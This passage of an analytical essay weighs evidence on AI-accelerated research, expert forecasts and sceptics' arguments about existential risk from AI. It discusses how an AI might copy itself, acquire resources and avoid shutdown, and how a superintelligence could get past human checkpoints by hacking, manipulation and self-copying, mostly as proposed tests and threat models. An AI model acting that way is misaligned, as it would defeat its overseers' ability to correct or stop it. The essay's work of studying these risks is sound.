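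OpenAI's claims are also based on its own measurements. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". People set the priorities, and the system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

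### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published better evidence from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models scored below their true ability, which would make the recent gains look too large.

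Anthropic had previously reported a smaller effect, saying in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold.

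On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the warning threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the announcement, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore mainly a forecast, and it appeared in a document for investors, who welcome news of rapid progress.

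A speedup in AI progress does not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers began training models to reason. AI was doing little research then, so a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the recent acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of that acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain.

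Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the public still sees little of the argument for the conclusion.

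A doubled pace on a benchmark index is also hard to interpret. Ord points out that progress in computer chess looks linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and neither scale is clearly right. The same improvement in AI could look like an acceleration on one index and steady progress on another.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can double the speed of research without starting an explosion. If the feedback is weak, progress speeds up, then either holds at the faster pace or slows again as ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to be self-sustaining. Two of them stress in a note for METR (2026) that their estimates are "very loose". They are least certain about how much a more capable model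 speeds up the search for better algorithms. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They also cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The note dates from July, before METR investigated and found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, less than a year away. He notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. His extrapolation also naively assumes that AI will take over the remaining research as easily as it took over the first part. McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training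 a model.

Those contributions probably depend on the judgement that research agents lacked when Kirgis and colleagues tested them. If AI never acquires that judgement, people will remain the bottleneck, as in Tadepalli's model. But even a permanent doubling of the pace of research would matter to anyone who thinks a threatening system is possible but far off, since work that would have taken 20 years would take 10.

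AI research done by AI would matter less to someone who thinks present methods cannot produce a system that could threaten humanity, because faster research with the same methods would only reach their limits sooner. But that sceptic would also have to believe that AI researchers will not discover better methods. One reason for doubt, according to Ord, is that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of model good at tasks whose answers a program cannot check. An AI researcher may have to wait a year to find out whether a change makes a model better at running a business for a year.

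## How sure can anyone be, and what follows for caution?

Nobody can yet calculate whether AI researchers, human or artificial, will overcome the remaining obstacles, so people deciding how much to prepare often ask what informed people expect. Very few informed people think general machine intelligence is impossible, but they disagree widely about when it will arrive and whether it could overpower humanity.

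### What informed people expect

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument and give a probability for each premise. They worked alone at first, then debated as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that they gave a median of 80% to the first premise, that building APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. This is higher than his own 65%, yet they gave the whole argument only 1%. Most of the difference comes from the later premises, because the group doubted the power of such systems much more than the possibility of building them. For example, they gave only a 5% chance that systems which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity.

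Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. When 21 superforecasters worked alone, their answers on the first premise ranged from 5% to about 92%. The group also gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by 2070. That is compatible with 80% for APS systems, which need not be fully general, but Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions can explain so large a gap. He moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' total, because their written arguments did not persuade him and their record on questions decades ahead is less proven, though his own is no better established.

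Other surveys covered larger or more recent groups. AAAI (2025), a professional association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Two thirds were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in spring 2026. In October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, whose answers appear in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

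| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | When will there be a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated? | 2098 |
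| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | If AGI arrives before 2100, when will it arrive? | Median of 2050 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | When will AGI arrive? | 22% said it already exists, 44% within five years, 4% never |

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites the AAAI result in arguing that AGI is remote. But the AAAI question was only about scaling up current approaches, and a researcher who thinks something new is needed may still expect someone to find it soon. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already exists or will within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% gave both answers.

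The AI Impacts results show how much forecasts depend on a question's wording. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, yet the forecast dates for the two are 56 years apart. AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. Its sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues where it looked for names.

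The Forecasting Research Institute sets a high standard for AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Combined with their median date, this implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. However, a system could threaten humanity without meeting this standard, and one that met it could still lose a conflict with humans.

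### Why neither side persuades the other

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out why informed people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to read and debate for about eight weeks. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

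The sceptics and the worried group were much closer in their views of the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. The sceptics therefore did not think dangerous AI was impossible. They expected slower change and had more confidence in people's ability to respond. Each group also thought the other was making the more extraordinary claim and so had the burden of proof.

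The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The sceptics' starting point helps to explain this. For a sceptic to go from 0.12% to 20%, her odds have to rise about 208-fold, from 0.0012 to 0.25. If each new finding were twice as likely if the worried group was right as if it was wrong, she would need about eight independent findings. She therefore isn't being stubborn if one alarming incident hardly changes her estimate.

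A much larger sample of arguments shows a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. In disputes about existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or what causes what, and only 11% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the classification relied on language models. Still, the result is encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts more easily than values.

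### Is it like worrying about overpopulation on Mars?

Some sceptics argue that because we may be unable to build dangerous AI, we need not prepare for it. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave two replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

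His first, which Yampolskiy also gave, is that people may need a long time to develop safety measures. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If making advanced AI safe took 15 years and the work started in 2027, it would finish in 2042, the year by which the AI Impacts respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people.

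His second reply is that companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The second reply is convincing. The first favours Russell too much, because its asteroid is certain to arrive. A better comparison is 2024 YR4, a real asteroid big enough to destroy a city. In February 2025, astronomers briefly put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 3%. They gave it priority on large telescopes, and within days the new measurements had all but ruled out an impact. The 3% chance was enough to justify closer observation, but not an evacuation.

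The same reasoning applies to AI, and it can be put as a rule. A precaution is worth its cost C if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is how much it lowers the probability of the disaster and L is the loss the disaster would cause. Take the total of about 0.8% that results from putting only 10% on Carlsmith's first premise. A $10 billion research programme that cut this risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.08 percentage points. It would pay for itself if the loss were more than $12.5 trillion, which is roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. An existential catastrophe would cost far more than that.

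A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody knows whether the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, or at all, and that with a large enough loss, the formula would justify almost any spending on almost any imaginary danger. The case for precaution therefore needs evidence that the danger is realistic and that the measure would help, and expensive measures need better evidence than cheap ones. A modest chance of catastrophe can justify safety research, independent testing and better isolation of agents, but it does not by itself justify a permanent ban on advanced AI.

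Many people who doubt that present methods will produce AGI already favour caution. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij’s Shortform*. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of them both held this view and doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

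### Could we wait until the danger is closer?

Reassurances about the limits of AI can go out of date quickly, which weakens the case for waiting for clearer signs of danger. Brookings argued in July 2025 that there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. It also said that research on making AI pursue the intended goals should continue. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that produced poor research but did all the engineering for two research projects.

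Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider a more careful version, which they call the checkpoints argument. Before AI could destroy us, people would have to build it, automate the economy and give it access to weapons, and they could stop at any of these points. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's simpler version, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

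Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get around the later checkpoints by hacking, manipulating people and making copies of itself. This reply largely assumes what the sceptic disputes, because they define superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything and then infer that it would get past the checkpoints. Their doubts about the first checkpoint are better supported. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so they might not recognise a dangerous one in time, and competition discourages them from stopping. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined it.

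Companies have since become more willing to talk about slowing down. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that companies could simply stop on their own. A checkpoint protects people only if someone has prepared by deciding what would count as reaching it and who would then have to stop.

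### Do invented probabilities tell us anything?

People in this debate call an estimate of the chance of catastrophe a "p(doom)", and one November 2026 essay is titled *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Astronomers calculated the impact odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 from measurements of its orbit. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI, so critics say the numbers are invented and carry no information.

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models, and their answer matched the researchers' median. Kauk does not treat this as independent support, because the models have probably learned from published polls.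 People may also copy each other's estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but called 10% within a decade not unreasonable (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

The estimates also differ in the time periods and conditions they cover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Irving puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so the two figures can't be meaningfully averaged.

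But the critics go too far if they conclude that the risk is negligible. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can know that it is tiny, and the sceptics' 0.12% is as much an invention as the worried group's 20%. The estimates are still useful as a record of what forecasters believe. We know only from the superforecasters' figures for each premise that they thought an advanced system was likely to be built but unlikely to defeat humanity. Because the probability is so uncertain, a sensible policy should not depend on whether it is 2% or 10%. The $10 billion programme, if it works, would be worthwhile at either figure.

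### Does the subject distract from present harms?

AI already does harm by spreading false information, invading privacy and treating people unfairly. Critics such as Gebru say that talk of extinction draws attention away from these problems. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found little. They note that California's governor signed laws against faked videos but vetoed a bill aimed mainly at catastrophic risks, and they cite a study in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction increased.

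That evidence is weak, because ChatGPT made people more interested in everything about AI, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without the attention to existential risk. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute. But the critics have not shown that the distraction is large, though Swoboda and colleagues accept some real trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to keep an advanced system under control.

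Experts who rank the risks together mix present and future ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were false information, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyber attacks, and concentration of power.

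The Breakthrough Journal argues more narrowly that a fixation on extinction distracts from other catastrophes. It notes that the nuclear war in RAND's study could kill billions without causing extinction. It is right that a disaster does not have to kill everyone to be worth preventing. This is a reason to prepare for a wider range of disasters, and many precautions, such as securing computer networks, would help with all of them.

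None of this helps determine whether a threatening system is possible. If it is impossible, the complaint about distraction is correct and all the money spent preparing for such a system is wasted. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how much to spend on that preparation and how much on other problems.

### Does the story serve the industry?

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He says its leaders have cultivated a myth of brilliant men creating machines that the rest of us cannot understand, and that the supposed danger makes their product look more impressive. He thinks the right response is to reject this framing rather than argue about probabilities.

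Some insiders agree that people should be wary of what developers say. In a series of interviews that SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. The interviewees are also unrepresentative, because the organisers found them through their own contacts and a disproportionate number came from safety teams.

But commercial interest does not explain the worry very well. Most industries with dangerous products play the danger down, as Swoboda and colleagues point out about tobacco and energy companies, because alarm invites regulation. Half of the respondents in the AI Impacts sample put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and probably too few of them come from the leading companies to explain that result. Ball could answer that academics have absorbed the industry's story, and some may have,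 but Turing and Good raised similar concerns long before the industry existed.

Sceptics can have interests too. Meta, which has less to gain from strict rules, donates to Brookings, though Brookings says donors do not influence its findings. A person's interests are a good reason to check their evidence, but they aren't evidence of whether an AI that could threaten humanity is possible.

### Who has to prove what?

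Russell complained in 2019 that sceptics had not even tried to explain why superintelligent AI would never be developed. Landgrebe and Smith have since tried, as have van Rooij and colleagues. Their arguments fail as proofs, but that does not show that anyone will succeed in building superintelligent AI.

The burden of proof depends on what a person claims and wants done. Someone who says that a threatening system is impossible needs a proof, and someone who says that it will kill everyone needs a strong argument that it would succeed. A person who proposes a modest precaution needs to show only that the danger is realistic. Companies that want to build ever more capable systems also bear a burden of proof, because other people would share the consequences of a mistake. Similarly, a drug company has to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, rather than leaving the public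 to prove that it is poisonous. But nobody yet has a test for AI that is as good as a clinical trial.

Neither side can wait for final proof. A catastrophe would refute the sceptic too late to be useful, and a safe year does not refute someone who expects the danger later. They could still agree on results that should change their minds:

| Question | Result that should worry a sceptic | Result that should reassure a risk researcher |
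|---|---|---|
| Can AI do unfamiliar work? | It does well for months in new jobs with vague goals | Its results on such work stay flat for years despite heavy investment |
| Can it survive without its developer? | Independent testers find that it can copy itself, pay for computers and avoid removal | It keeps failing at this while its other abilities improve |
| Can it beat prepared opponents? | It repeatedly defeats well-equipped defenders who expect an attack | Defenders with similar AI keep winning, even from a poor position |
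| Can it improve itself? | It makes the most important advances in training its successor without help | It does most of the research, but progress does not speed up |

Both sides would have to choose the tests, thresholds and dates before seeing any results. Otherwise the sceptic could say that any test an AI passed was too easy, and the risk researcher could dismiss each failure as temporary. Marcus and Brundage set their terms in advance when they bet on ten tasks, but those tasks measure what AI can do when nobody is trying to stop it.
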